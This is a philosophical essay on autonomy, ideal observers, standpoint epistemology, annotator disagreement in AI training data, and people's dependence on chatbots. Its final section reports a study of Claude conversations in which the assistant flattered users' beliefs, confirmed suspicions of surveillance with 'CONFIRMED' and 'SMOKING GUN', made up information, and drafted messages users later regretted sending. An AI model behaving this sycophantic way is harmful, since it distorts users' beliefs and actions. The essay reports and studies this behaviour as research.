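Andrea Westlund's dialogical account of autonomy requires people to be disposed to answer for their commitments when challenged, but not to win the argument. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and she considers only the one who is prepared to respond to criticism autonomous. In her *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, she adds that she was never strongly tempted to explain self-government through a "true" self. Natalie Stoljar objects in *Answerability* that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy,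 since someone who has thoroughly absorbed oppressive norms may be very good at defending them.

### Is the Deferential Wife autonomous?

Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these philosophers are describing different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination is having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions. Self-governance is having the skills to do so, and self-authorisation is regarding yourself as entitled to. The Deferential Wife shows how much depends on which of these a theory emphasises:

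| Account | Is she autonomous? |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes, because she wholeheartedly endorses her deference. |
| Christman | Yes, unless learning how she came to be deferential would alienate her from it. |
| Marilyn Friedman, another proceduralist | Yes, if she has reflected on her role and endorses it, but less so than a woman who rejects subservience. |
| Meyers | Perhaps in everyday decisions, but probably not in the overall direction of her life. |
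| Wolf and early Benson | Only if she is able to recognise reasons to treat herself as her husband's equal. |
| Hill (strong substantive) | No, because she fails to respect herself as a moral equal. |
| Oshana | No, because she is in fact subservient, whether or not she wants to be. |
| Westlund | Almost certainly not, since she can probably justify herself only by citing her husband's reasons. |
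| Mackenzie | She may have the opportunities and the skills, but she probably lacks self-authorisation. |

Some of these verdicts depend on details that Hill left out. Westlund imagines the wife telling a friend about a planned move to Minneapolis. Jackson explains that people can defer for reasons of their own, such as believing that their mother is wise and loves them. A self-abnegating person, by contrast, can only justify deferring by deferring again. If the wife could explain what she gets out of the move, Westlund's verdict might change.

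Garnett argues that an autonomous person can't defer to others but can still take their advice and care for them. He defines deference as treating the mere fact that someone wants something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. Following a doctor's advice isn't deference, because you are relying on the doctor's judgment. If you found out your doctor had a grudge against you and wanted you to take the wrong medicine, you would take the one the doctor actually judged best for you. Caring for someone isn't deference either, since a devoted wife may refuse to buy her husband the cigarettes he wants. Her marriage may be unjust if both spouses look after his interests and neither looks after hers, but she isn't deferring to him. This distinction answers the objection that autonomy is incompatible with care ethics because an autonomous person can't be devoted to anyone.

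The Deferential Wife lets her husband's will rule her. Garnett compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of serving in the army, enlists freely and then has to obey orders. The soldier has autonomously chosen a life with less autonomy. In the same way, the wife may be autonomous in choosing to defer, but not in the decisions she then leaves to her husband. This explains why people can feel pulled both towards calling her autonomous and towards denying it.

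### Adaptive preferences

The fable of the fox and the grapes is the classic example of an adaptive preference. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides he doesn't want them. The social theorist Jon Elster described this as an unconscious process that spares us the discomfort of wanting what we can't have. It differs from learning. If the fox had tasted the grapes and found them sour, he would have had a good reason to change his mind.

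Other adaptive preferences come from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband was violent. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that putting up with it was part of a woman's lot. Unlike the fox, she may never have had a contrary preference to give up.

Accepting restrictions isn't always adaptive in either sense. Uma Narayan writes about women in an Indian Sufi community who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They seem to be making a conscious bargain, since they know that these practices limit their education and make them dependent on men, but also value the standing they gain.

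A woman who has stopped wanting to leave, one who never thought of leaving, and one who has weighed the costs may all prefer to stay, so we can't distinguish them by their preferences alone. Offering better options helps somewhat, because someone who starts wanting a thing once it is within reach probably never disliked it. But someone might also refuse an option that would be good for them out of lifelong habit.

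Some philosophers regard adaptive preferences as a clear example of preferences that are not autonomous, but Serene Khader thinks a preference can be fully autonomous and still be incompatible with a person's basic flourishing. On her view, we can believe that Vasanti deserves a much better life without claiming that she is unable to decide for herself.

### Khader's case against constitutive accounts

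Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that feminists should reject accounts on which autonomy partly consists in having better social conditions than oppressed people actually have. Oshana's account is one example. Westlund's isn't, because people can be disposed to answer for themselves even in an unjust society. Khader's main argument is about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good:

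1. Being autonomous entitles people to make the decisions about their own lives.
2. On these accounts, autonomy partly consists in living under decent social conditions.
3. Oppressed people, by definition, lack some of those conditions.
4. So oppressed people are less entitled to run their own lives than the people who dominate them are to run theirs.

The usual objection to coercing people for their own good is that it violates their autonomy, but this objection is weak if they have little autonomy. These accounts may even imply that coercion makes people more autonomous, if it gives them options they didn't have. A procedural theorist might also conclude that an oppressed woman lacks autonomy, but this wouldn't follow from the definition, so the theorist would have to show that she in particular can't reflect well enough.

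Khader's second argument is that the accounts hide how social change can harm the people it is meant to help. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and tries to seem agreeable, because this makes her colleagues and clients more likely to see her as competent and less likely to see her as hostile. Suppose she has come to enjoy doing these things, and reformers take away the opportunity. Women may have more options in the long run, but Lydia loses something she cares about. A theorist who counts opportunities as part of autonomy can say that her gains make up for this loss. Similarly, the women Narayan describes depended on income from a shrine that attracted visitors partly because of the women's visible purity. Closing the shrine would have hurt them, and reformers might not have realised this without asking them.

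Lydia's example also shows why these accounts can lead to bad advice. If she keeps up her appearance, she helps to preserve an unfair expectation, but if she stops, she may lose good cases and promotions. Under an ideal of autonomy based on a just society, she should act as if she already lived in one, which would harm her career. Under an ideal based on success in her actual society, she should keep complying.

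Oshana, who defends a constitutive account, replies that bad social conditions, rather than concepts, reduce people's autonomy. She also accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes justified. Khader answers that when several definitions are reasonable, we should consider what people will do with them. She cites the editors of a 2018 book on autonomy, who report that some people do infer from relational accounts that they needn't respect certain women's choices. This is a good reason to use these accounts carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about what self-government is.

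Stoljar replies that women need the freedom to go against oppressive norms, which calls for giving them more options rather than forcing them. Khader objects that we normally avoid forcing people to take up options because we respect their autonomy. Some opportunities also depend on coercion. For instance, the best way to give people the opportunity to avoid rubella is to make vaccination compulsory.

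Mackenzie can say that an oppressed woman has the skills to govern herself but lacks opportunities, and that people's rationality is what protects them from coercion. Khader thinks Mackenzie still needs to explain why someone's own judgement should outweigh new opportunities when the two conflict, since both are supposed to be parts of autonomy.

A defender could instead deny that people need to be highly autonomous to have a right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which protects them from unchecked paternalism, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Narayan's standard is low, and would respect the choices of any normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and isn't literally being coerced. We could use this standard to decide whose choices to respect, and a more demanding one to criticise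 society. Khader would ask why we should call the second standard "autonomy" when we already have the word "opportunity". But that disagreement is mostly about words, because nobody could still use the demanding standard to justify overruling Lydia.

It also matters who judges whether someone is autonomous. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, discusses cases where people's own sense of their autonomy conflicts with an outsider's judgement, and favours a dialogical approach. Talking to Lydia would at least reveal drawbacks that outsiders can't see.

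### Dependence and the terms of help

Disabled people have long had to argue that needing help doesn't mean giving up control. People who get help every day can still demand self-determination, as disability rights activists do with the slogan "Nothing about us without us." Disability scholars also point out that people who seem independent rely on a great deal of support. Someone in a powered wheelchair may travel alone, but only because other people pave the roads, generate the electricity and repair the chair.

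Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology, published from 2011 to 2025. They found that the papers often used "autonomy" to mean doing things without help. For example, one study described a smartwatch system that was meant to promote children's autonomy but reduced their parents' involvement even when the children preferred to work with their parents.

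Jang and colleagues argue that dependence isn't the opposite of independence. People are dependent when they lack power over the terms on which they act or get help. This can happen to people who manage alone as well as to people who rely on others:

| | Others set the terms | The person's terms are upheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone** | People who don't speak in social virtual reality are isolated because the platforms favour voice chat. | People with chronic illnesses can withdraw to rest without losing future support. |
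| **Acting with others** | Families wait months for an insurer to approve a child's equipment. | People who stutter can use an "I'm not done" signal in video calls, and the group respects it. |

On this view, the aim is to give people more control over their decisions, not to have them do more without help. Some wheelchair users would rather have a carer do a task than struggle with a device that isn't worth the effort. Getting help doesn't make them dependent if they can choose it and change their minds.

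The review is better evidence for this distinction than for how common each situation is, because the first author picked its 90 papers from a set of 605 for their rich ideas about independence and relying on others. The distinction is also hard to apply to people with severe cognitive disabilities, who may need someone to interpret what terms they would want.

Like Oshana, Jang and colleagues think the right psychology isn't enough for autonomy. Other people and institutions also have to uphold a person's decisions. But their view is less open to Khader's objection. If an insurer ignores what a disabled woman wants, the remedy is for the insurer to listen to her, so her lack of power can't be a reason to overrule her again.

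### What a utility function leaves open

The Deferential Wife could satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory. If she ranks every option as her husband does, and his preferences satisfy the axioms, then hers do too, and the same utility function represents them both. It would also represent a wife who simply shared his tastes. Garnett describes a woman who has always wanted a grand house, designer clothes and a traditional marriage, and who picks a husband who wants the same. She looks deferential, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for a new husband. A modeller could tell the two women apart by seeing what they do when their husbands' wishes change, but this wouldn't settle whether the Deferential Wife defers autonomously.

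Deference can't go both ways, however. If each spouse wants only what the other wants, then

*U*(wife) = *U*(husband) and *U*(husband) = *U*(wife),

which is true whatever the numbers are. As Garnett points out, such a couple could never form a preference about anything else.

The axioms do not specify where preferences come from, so they are compatible with both the claim that relationships help to cause autonomy and the claim that relationships are part of it. They also leave open whether autonomy requires endorsement, competence, self-respect, answerability or power.

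The axioms do conflict with some views about ambivalence. Meyers and others deny that autonomous people need fully coherent desires. Someone who inherits two cultural traditions may feel drawn to both ways of life, neither preferring one nor being indifferent between them. This preferential gap violates completeness. A theorist who thinks that autonomy requires rationality, and that rationality requires completeness, has to conclude that this person falls short of autonomy, but Meyers doesn't have to.

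Treating utility as a measure of what is good for a person creates more conflicts. It contradicts Hill, who thinks the Deferential Wife is wrong to count herself as less important, and Khader, who thinks that even autonomous preferences can be bad for the people who have them. If we decide how to help people solely by the preferences their choices reveal, we also contradict Frankfurt, since we would have to keep the reluctant smoker supplied with cigarettes.

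The view of Jang and colleagues is consistent with the axioms, but it affects which outcomes a modeller should list. Suppose two people prefer getting help with dressing to doing it alone. One of them decides when the helper comes and what to wear, and the other has to accept whatever the helper decides. If the only outcomes listed are "dressed alone" and "dressed with help", both people will have the same ranking, and it won't show that one of them is dependent.

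## Can an ideal reasoner judge values from no particular position?

A modeller who lists only "dressed alone" and "dressed with help" has overlooked who decides when the helper comes. Someone who has needed such help would probably have thought of it. People can also misjudge their own situation, as Vasanti did when she took violence to be part of a woman's lot. One way to address such blind spots is to ask what someone without blind spots would conclude. Critics object that everyone judges from some position, and that people who think they judge from none have usually mistaken their own for a neutral one.

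### An observer who knows everything

The philosopher Roderick Firth gave the idea its best-known form in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his theory, to call an action right is to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or imagine all of them, has no stake in the matter or passions that sway it, and is consistent and otherwise normal. Its knowledge must be limited to nonmoral facts because the definition of rightness would be circular if the observer already needed to know what was right. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's admission that any plausible description of the observer will be "a partial description of God".

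*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) describes attractions of ideal observer theory, drawing on the philosopher Richard Brandt. The theory explains why people value advice from someone knowledgeable and impartial, and why they drop opinions they trace to ignorance or self-interest. It also allows moral opinions to be correct or incorrect without requiring moral facts that exist independently of anyone's reactions.

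Firth's observer differs from the rational agent of decision theory, though both can serve as ideals for correcting people's preferences. The four axioms require consistency, but not impartiality or knowledge. Expected utility is useful to agents who don't know what will happen. If an observer knew every fact, including facts about the future, an option's expected utility would be the utility of its actual outcome. The observer has more in common with AIXI, whose computation takes place outside the world it models.

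### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from actual people. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want under better conditions, to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. His examples explain the conditions:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| If we knew more | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. |
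| If we thought faster | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. |
| If we were more the people we wish we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. |
| If we had grown up further together | The AI should not work out who Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. |

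Yudkowsky expects some wishes to be hard to extrapolate. A wish has a lot of *spread* if the person might come to want any of several things. It is *muddled* if the person would complain whether or not it was granted. It is *distant* if the person would find it hard to understand today. When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI is supposed to stop and consult a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

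Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would weigh people's wishes by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it extrapolates our wishes very far and finds that we would probably come to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow today. This might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have but not filling our lives with them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the proposal only to developers of an extremely advanced AI who are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets.

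The condition about growing up together makes this ideal less detached than Firth's. Yudkowsky includes it partly because other people help to make us nicer, which a theorist of relational autonomy could accept. But the result may depend on whose company the AI imagines for us. Suppose it extrapolates the Deferential Wife. Yudkowsky wants the AI to consider only the desires she would want considered, and she would presumably include her deference, since she is proud of it. She might defer even more if she grew up further with her husband, but stop if she did so among women who had left such marriages. Yudkowsky allows the extrapolated people to decide to exclude some social influences, but the AI has to imagine some company for them before they can decide anything.

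The AI might also do all this from the outside, using a complete readout of each person's brain. Yudkowsky warns that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are too inclined to interfere with each other's lives "for their own good". He doesn't hold a superintelligence to the same rule. An AI could therefore act on conclusions about a person that the person had never had a chance to dispute.

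### The god trick

The feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who trained as a biologist, called the claim to see everything from nowhere the "god trick", a term still in use. Her *Situated Knowledges* (1988) was mainly criticising a common picture of science. Haraway considered how seeing works and argued that every eye and every camera picks out some features of the world and misses others. Dogs, for example, have few cells for colour vision, but a large part of their nervous system deals with smells. A published colour photograph of Jupiter began as digital signals from a space probe, which somebody turned into a picture.

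Haraway still thinks some accounts of the world are better than others. She wants a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of a real world, and thinks people are more likely to give such accounts if they make clear where they are looking from, so that others can hold them responsible.

Kawall discusses the god trick as an objection to ideal observers, along with similar objections from other feminist philosophers. Margaret Urban Walker asks why moral philosophers so seldom picture the person deliberating as a close friend, a loving parent or an experienced counsellor, all of whom have ways of finding out what a situation is like for the people in it. Marilyn Friedman recommends dialogue because others may notice prejudices that we can't see in ourselves. Kawall replies that Firth was explaining what makes an action right, not telling people how to deliberate. On this view, people should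 use friendship and dialogue if these help them reach the judgements an ideal observer would make. Kawall adds that we can predict an ideal observer's reactions without becoming one, just as we can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate.

This is a good defence of Firth, but it is less help to a developer who wants to build the ideal into a machine. The machine has to work out what people would want and then act on it, so it needs a procedure as well as a standard. Kawall thinks that well-informed people of good character can usually anticipate an ideal observer's reactions, and that seems right for his example of torture. It is less plausible when people don't realise they are missing something. Someone who mistakes a threat for a friendly remark, for example, won't look for the fact that makes it a threat.

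Ben-Moshe, who is sceptical of some of Kawall's replies, prefers a less godlike observer, the impartial spectator described by the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. People learn to see themselves through the eyes of those who judge them. They then notice that these judges are sometimes ill-informed or have something to gain, and imagine a judge who is neither. This spectator may still share the biases of its society. An impartial slaveholder, for example, might weigh the interests of everyone he thinks counts, but count only other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe argues that the spectator overcomes this by dropping the arbitrary limit on who counts. That tells us whose interests to consider, but we may need to learn from the people concerned what those interests are.

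### Position and advantage

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* describes situated knowledge as the central concept of feminist epistemology, the branch of feminist philosophy that studies knowledge. This is the thesis that what people know, and how they judge evidence, depends on their social and bodily position. *The Bias Paradox* (Engqvist, 2020) illustrates it with a story, inspired by a real case, about two scientists who want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more often when the females are ovulating. Karl assumes that the males take the initiative and spends months trying to find out how they know when to do so. Josephine has spent years watching other scientists neglect females, so she considers whether the females take the initiative and finds that they do.

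The epistemic-advantage thesis holds that people in marginalised positions can know some things better than people in dominant ones. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls this an "inversion thesis" and considers it the central insight of standpoint theory. It doesn't follow from the situated-knowledge thesis, since every position might reveal and hide about as much as any other. To support it, Engqvist argues that outsiders know their own experience and also pick up much of what the dominant group knows, because society is built around that group. On this account, members of the dominant group can get by without learning what outsiders know. The argument is strongest for knowledge of how a society treats its outsiders, and it gives no reason to think a cleaner would predict bond prices better than a manager.

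*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) explains that standpoint theorists distinguish a person's social position from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically together about their circumstances and resisting oppression. Women did this when they worked out the concept of sexual harassment. Belonging to a marginalised group therefore isn't enough, since some women may never acquire such a standpoint, and some men may do so by taking part in the same work. Haraway also warns against romanticising the view from below, writing that the standpoints of oppressed people are not "innocent" and need as much critical examination as any others.

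In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), the philosopher Sandra Harding bases a research method on these ideas. She argues that researchers should begin with the lives of marginalised people, and not just with the questions already asked in their own discipline. She calls the result strong objectivity, and in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below* she contrasts it with the "weak objectivity" of supposedly value-free science. Repeating a study can expose one researcher's carelessness but not an assumption that all the researchers share, so ten more scientists like Karl would have looked for the same thing.

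Alison Adam, a scholar of technology, applied feminist epistemology to AI in work from the 1990s and in a 2000 article. She examined systems including Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write it down as logical statements. Her criticism, as Vendramin explains in *Is Artificial Intelligence Gender-Free?*, starts from traditional epistemology, which studies claims of the form "S knows that *p*", where S could be anybody. AI researchers followed this tradition, so their systems recorded *p* and left out S. Suppose an engineer enters the statement that people go home after work to rest. Someone who goes home to cook and do the laundry might disagree, but the statement would be stored as a fact about people in general. Adam argued that such systems conceal a ranking of knowers, with the engineers at the top. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in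 *Label from Somewhere*, credit her with showing how systems like Cyc imposed a single worldview while appearing objective.

Modern chatbots learn from text written by a huge number of people with conflicting opinions, so the criticism doesn't apply to them in quite the same way. But developers often remove S again when they collect training labels. The final dataset may contain a remark and the label "harmless", with no record of who disagreed or why.

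### If every view is partial, why prefer any?

The philosopher Louise Antony noticed that feminists were making two criticisms that seemed to undermine each other. They objected to male bias in science and philosophy, but they also rejected impartiality as an impossible and misleading ideal. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, asks what can be wrong with men's partiality if nobody can be impartial. She calls this the bias paradox. One of Engqvist's versions of it goes roughly as follows:

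1. All knowledge is situated.
2. Some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
3. If all knowledge is situated, nobody can know that some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
4. So standpoint theorists claim something that, on their own view, nobody can know.

Engqvist rejects step 3. In his example, a company asks its staff whether skin colour affects a person's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a white manager who went to a good private school, says no, because he is sure his colleagues would treat everyone fairly. Henry, a cleaner and a person of colour who went to a poor school, says yes, because many people of colour never get the education they would need. Each man's answer fits his existing beliefs, so both are *subjectively* justified. But only Henry's reasons are a reliable guide to the truth, so only he is *objectively* justified.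 Knowledge can therefore depend on social position even though some positions give people better reasons than others.

This removes the contradiction, but we only know that Henry is right because Engqvist tells us the facts. Magnus would also say that his own reasons were the reliable ones. To settle a real dispute like this, we would need evidence that both sides could examine, such as the schools that past chief executives attended.

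Engqvist also discusses a different answer from the philosopher Kristina Rolin. On her account, people are entitled to their beliefs by default, but they must defend or change any belief that someone challenges. The challenger doesn't need a neutral position. Engqvist worries that this makes justification depend too much on which challenges happen to come up, and too little on the world. If everyone in the company had Magnus's background, perhaps nobody would challenge him, which is also a reason to bring in people who would.

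Antony's solution is to stop treating bias as a fault in itself. Any limited set of observations fits infinitely many theories, so a mind without biases would learn less. Children master the grammar of their language by about the age of four, although what they hear fits many possible grammars. Antony draws on Noam Chomsky's theory that they can do this because their minds are biased from birth towards certain kinds of grammar. But a bias can do harm in the wrong setting. Antony compares this to a bent coin, which is useful in a magic show but unfair in a bet. For example, assuming that similar things share a hidden nature helps children learn about the world, but it encourages prejudice when they apply it to social groups.

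If Antony is right, we can prefer one partial view to another because it leads to the truth more often in the circumstances at hand. We can't be certain which view that is, but the same is true of most things we know. Kawall, who defends ideal observers, argues that we can know how one would react without being certain, and a standpoint theorist can say the same about which view is better.

Despite the charge of relativism, the thesis that knowledge is situated does not imply that truth depends on who you are. Karl's position explains why he was wrong about the monkeys, but it does not make his belief true for him. The thesis also does not imply that people are trapped in their positions, since Karl could learn from Josephine. Haraway opposes relativism as strongly as she opposes the god trick. In her view, someone who declares all positions equal also claims to judge from nowhere, and avoids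 saying which account is better.

### Ten annotators, outvoted

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot to recognise threats. One of the messages was sent to a woman who had recently separated from her husband and moved house. It says only "Lovely curtains in the new place." Of 100 annotators, 90 label it harmless. The other ten have had such messages or worked with people who have, so they recognise that the sender is threatening her by letting her know he has found her address.

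Majority voting labels the message "harmless" and discards the ten dissenting labels. Comparing replies does little better. Suppose annotators choose between a reply that suggests thanking the sender and one that warns the recipient she may be in danger, and they again split 90 to 10, with the majority preferring the suggestion to thank him. With β fixed at 1, the usual RLHF formula will score that reply ln(90/10), or about 2.2 units, higher than the warning.

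Most messages wouldn't get 100 annotators. If the developer draws five at random from a large pool in which one in ten would recognise the threat, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five will, and the data would then show perfect agreement. The chance that at least three will recognise it is below 1%.

Keeping all the labels would be an improvement, because the chatbot could learn that 10% of annotators saw a threat. If failing to warn about a real threat is twenty times as bad as giving a needless warning, it should warn the woman whenever the probability of a threat is above 1/21, or about 5%. But the share of annotators who see a threat is not the probability that there is one. Suppose that one in a hundred messages like this is a threat, and that the two groups of annotators respond as follows:

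| Annotators | Call a real threat a threat | Call a harmless message a threat | Effect of one "threat" label on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With relevant experience | 80% | 10% | Multiplies them by 8 |
| Without it | 1% | 1% | None |

Annotators without the experience are equally likely to say "harmless" whether or not the message is a threat, so their 90 labels don't change the odds. The odds of a threat start at 1 to 99. If the experienced annotators make their mistakes independently, three "threat" labels from them raise the odds to 512 to 99, a probability of about 84%. These figures illustrate the epistemic-advantage thesis for one kind of message. Before relying on the thesis, a developer has to find out how often each group is right.

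Without that information, the same 90–10 split could mean something else. The ten might be unusually suspicious, or might have misread the message. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that not every minority opinion is worth preserving, and they recommend asking annotators for their reasons as well as their labels. If one of the ten wrote "He's telling her he knows where she lives", many of the other annotators would probably change their minds after reading it. The annotators would then be closer to Yudkowsky's condition of knowing more, without anyone having to extrapolate what they would think.

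Fazelpour and Fleisher call the problem perspectival homogenisation, which happens when part of the development process wrongly removes or weakens relevant disagreement. It can start before anyone votes, if a developer recruits too few people who know the subject. Recruiting more women wouldn't necessarily solve this, since many women have never come across this kind of threat. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with advocacy groups and community experts, which here might mean the staff of a women's refuge.

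They also want annotators to have some contact with each other. People who expect disagreement prepare better arguments and look harder for flaws in opposing ones, and groups that disagree do better on some logic puzzles. Discussion takes time and can cause friction, so developers could limit it to cases where it is likely to help, or show annotators a dissenter's reasons instead. They argue that disagreement matters for factual questions too. In one of their examples, an evaluator realises that an AI's output could reveal private information if someone combined it with another dataset. Her colleagues don't know about that dataset, so her warning may look like an outlier. Similarly, all 100 annotators may agree that threats are bad and disagree only about whether the curtains message is one.

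### Asking annotators where they stand

In January 2026, Arzberger and colleagues published a test of one way to collect such reasons, which they call reflexive annotating. They recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Participants first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives for better or worse. They then rated the fairness of two texts, an advertisement for a secretary's job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had influenced their judgement, and explained how. This took 32 minutes on average, and five participants later gave one-hour interviews.

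The participants drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman cited her gender when objecting to the job advertisement's mention of a male-dominated executive team, but her ethnicity when objecting to the beauty advertisement. A dataset that recorded only her demographic details wouldn't show which part of her identity she drew on for each text. Others reasoned about experiences they hadn't had. One man said he had never faced discrimination in hiring but could easily imagine how upsetting it would be.

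Participants in the exercise also disagreed in ways that a rating would hide. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman wrote that this made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. Some participants also reconsidered their judgements. One had called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly.

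Identity tags were a poor substitute for the explanations. One participant wrote that luxury products might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but tagged the passage only with her gender. Other explanations were too short to interpret, including one that was just the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues think that people who wrote so little had decided not to put in more effort or emotion, but confusion or boredom could equally explain a one-word answer.

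Some participants found the task upsetting. A man of white and Black Caribbean descent said that remembering parts of his childhood could be "a little bit emotional". A white woman felt guilty when she thought about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable about sharing personal information until someone reassured her that Prolific wouldn't pass it on. Even without names, a combination of details may identify a person. For the curtains message, the most valuable explanations may come from annotators who would have to recall being stalked. The participants earned £9 an hour, and it seems wrong to make reliving such experiences a routine part of work at that rate.

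Time is another obstacle. Thirty people spent about 16 hours in total producing 60 ratings, at a cost of £2.40 per rating. At that price, 100,000 ratings would cost £240,000. Some of the time went on introductory exercises that regular annotators might need to do only once. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for difficult or high-stakes judgements.

It is also unclear how much the reflection changed people's judgements, because the study had no comparison group that rated the same texts without it. Participants had just written about their gender and ethnicity, and the researchers had designed both texts to raise issues of gender discrimination, so it isn't surprising that these topics came up. The study shows that some crowd workers can explain how their position affects a judgement, but not how often it does so when nobody asks them to reflect on it.

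### What would count as a better model?

Arzberger and colleagues chose fairness ratings to capture how people judge, rather than to produce data that a developer could optimise directly. They did not train a model on the participants' answers, so we don't know whether such explanations would make a chatbot better at recognising unfairness, let alone threats.

Some indirect evidence suggests that reflexive annotating might help. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite work in which including more perspectives, or learning from annotators without reducing their labels to a majority vote, made models more accurate and robust. But that work came before reflexive annotating, and their own conceptual article reports no new experiment. A direct comparison is missing. Developers could train otherwise identical models on majority labels, on everyone's separate labels, on labels with ordinary reasons, and on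 labels with reflections about the annotator's position. If ordinary reasons worked as well as reflections, annotators wouldn't need to disclose anything about their lives.

The results would depend heavily on how the developers scored the models. Imagine a test with 1,000 messages, of which 20 are disguised threats that most annotators would miss:

| | Trained on majority labels | Trained on labels with reasons |
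|---|---|---|
| Threats recognised | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement with majority labels | 100% | 95.5% |
| Correct overall | 98% | 96.5% |
| Cost, if a missed threat is as bad as 20 false alarms | 400 | 130 |

The model that recognises no threats does better on both percentages. If the developers instead took the correct answers from the ten annotators who recognise such threats, they would be assuming that those annotators are right, which the experiment is partly meant to test. Choosing the answer key is therefore a practical case of the bias paradox.

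For threats, developers could partly avoid the problem by finding out what happened after each message, such as whether the sender turned up at the house. Records of these events would be incomplete, because police and courts may not believe everyone who reports a threat. For the job advertisement, developers could measure whether its wording put off qualified applicants. But no later event would settle whether an advertisement that put off some of them was unfair, so developers would still have to decide whom to ask to judge that.

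## How should an AI assistant treat a person who comes to depend on it?

Developers can sometimes find out what happened after a threatening message, but they seldom learn what happens to someone who asks a chatbot for help with their life every day for months. The person may be getting through a bad time more easily, or may be losing the habit of making their own decisions, and a single conversation can look the same either way.

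People can depend on a chatbot for tasks and decisions or for company. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested a questionnaire that measures the two separately. Its items cover whether people feel less confident about decisions without the chatbot and whether they treat it as a genuine companion. Among 386 people in Spain who used a chatbot almost daily or felt they depended on one, the two kinds of dependence were related but distinct. Tran and colleagues don't assume that a high score means something is wrong.

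### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on when this kind of help goes wrong. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models did most of the reading. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which isn't a very demanding standard on a four-level scale.

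On the study's definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, of which they distinguish three kinds:

| Potential for | A severe case | Most common mechanism | Usual course of the conversation |
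|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | Agreeing with what the user already believes | Gets worse |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | Verdicts on people's character | Stays about the same |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude, in several parts of life | Complete scripts to use word for word | Stays about the same |

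Most reality distortion happens through a form of sycophancy, which Anthropic describes as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. In some conversations, Claude replied with "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" when a user suspected they were being watched.

Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate cases were much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

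A few conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of all the conversations studied, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, the user had done something that didn't fit their values. Typically, they had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message Claude had drafted, then come back and said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

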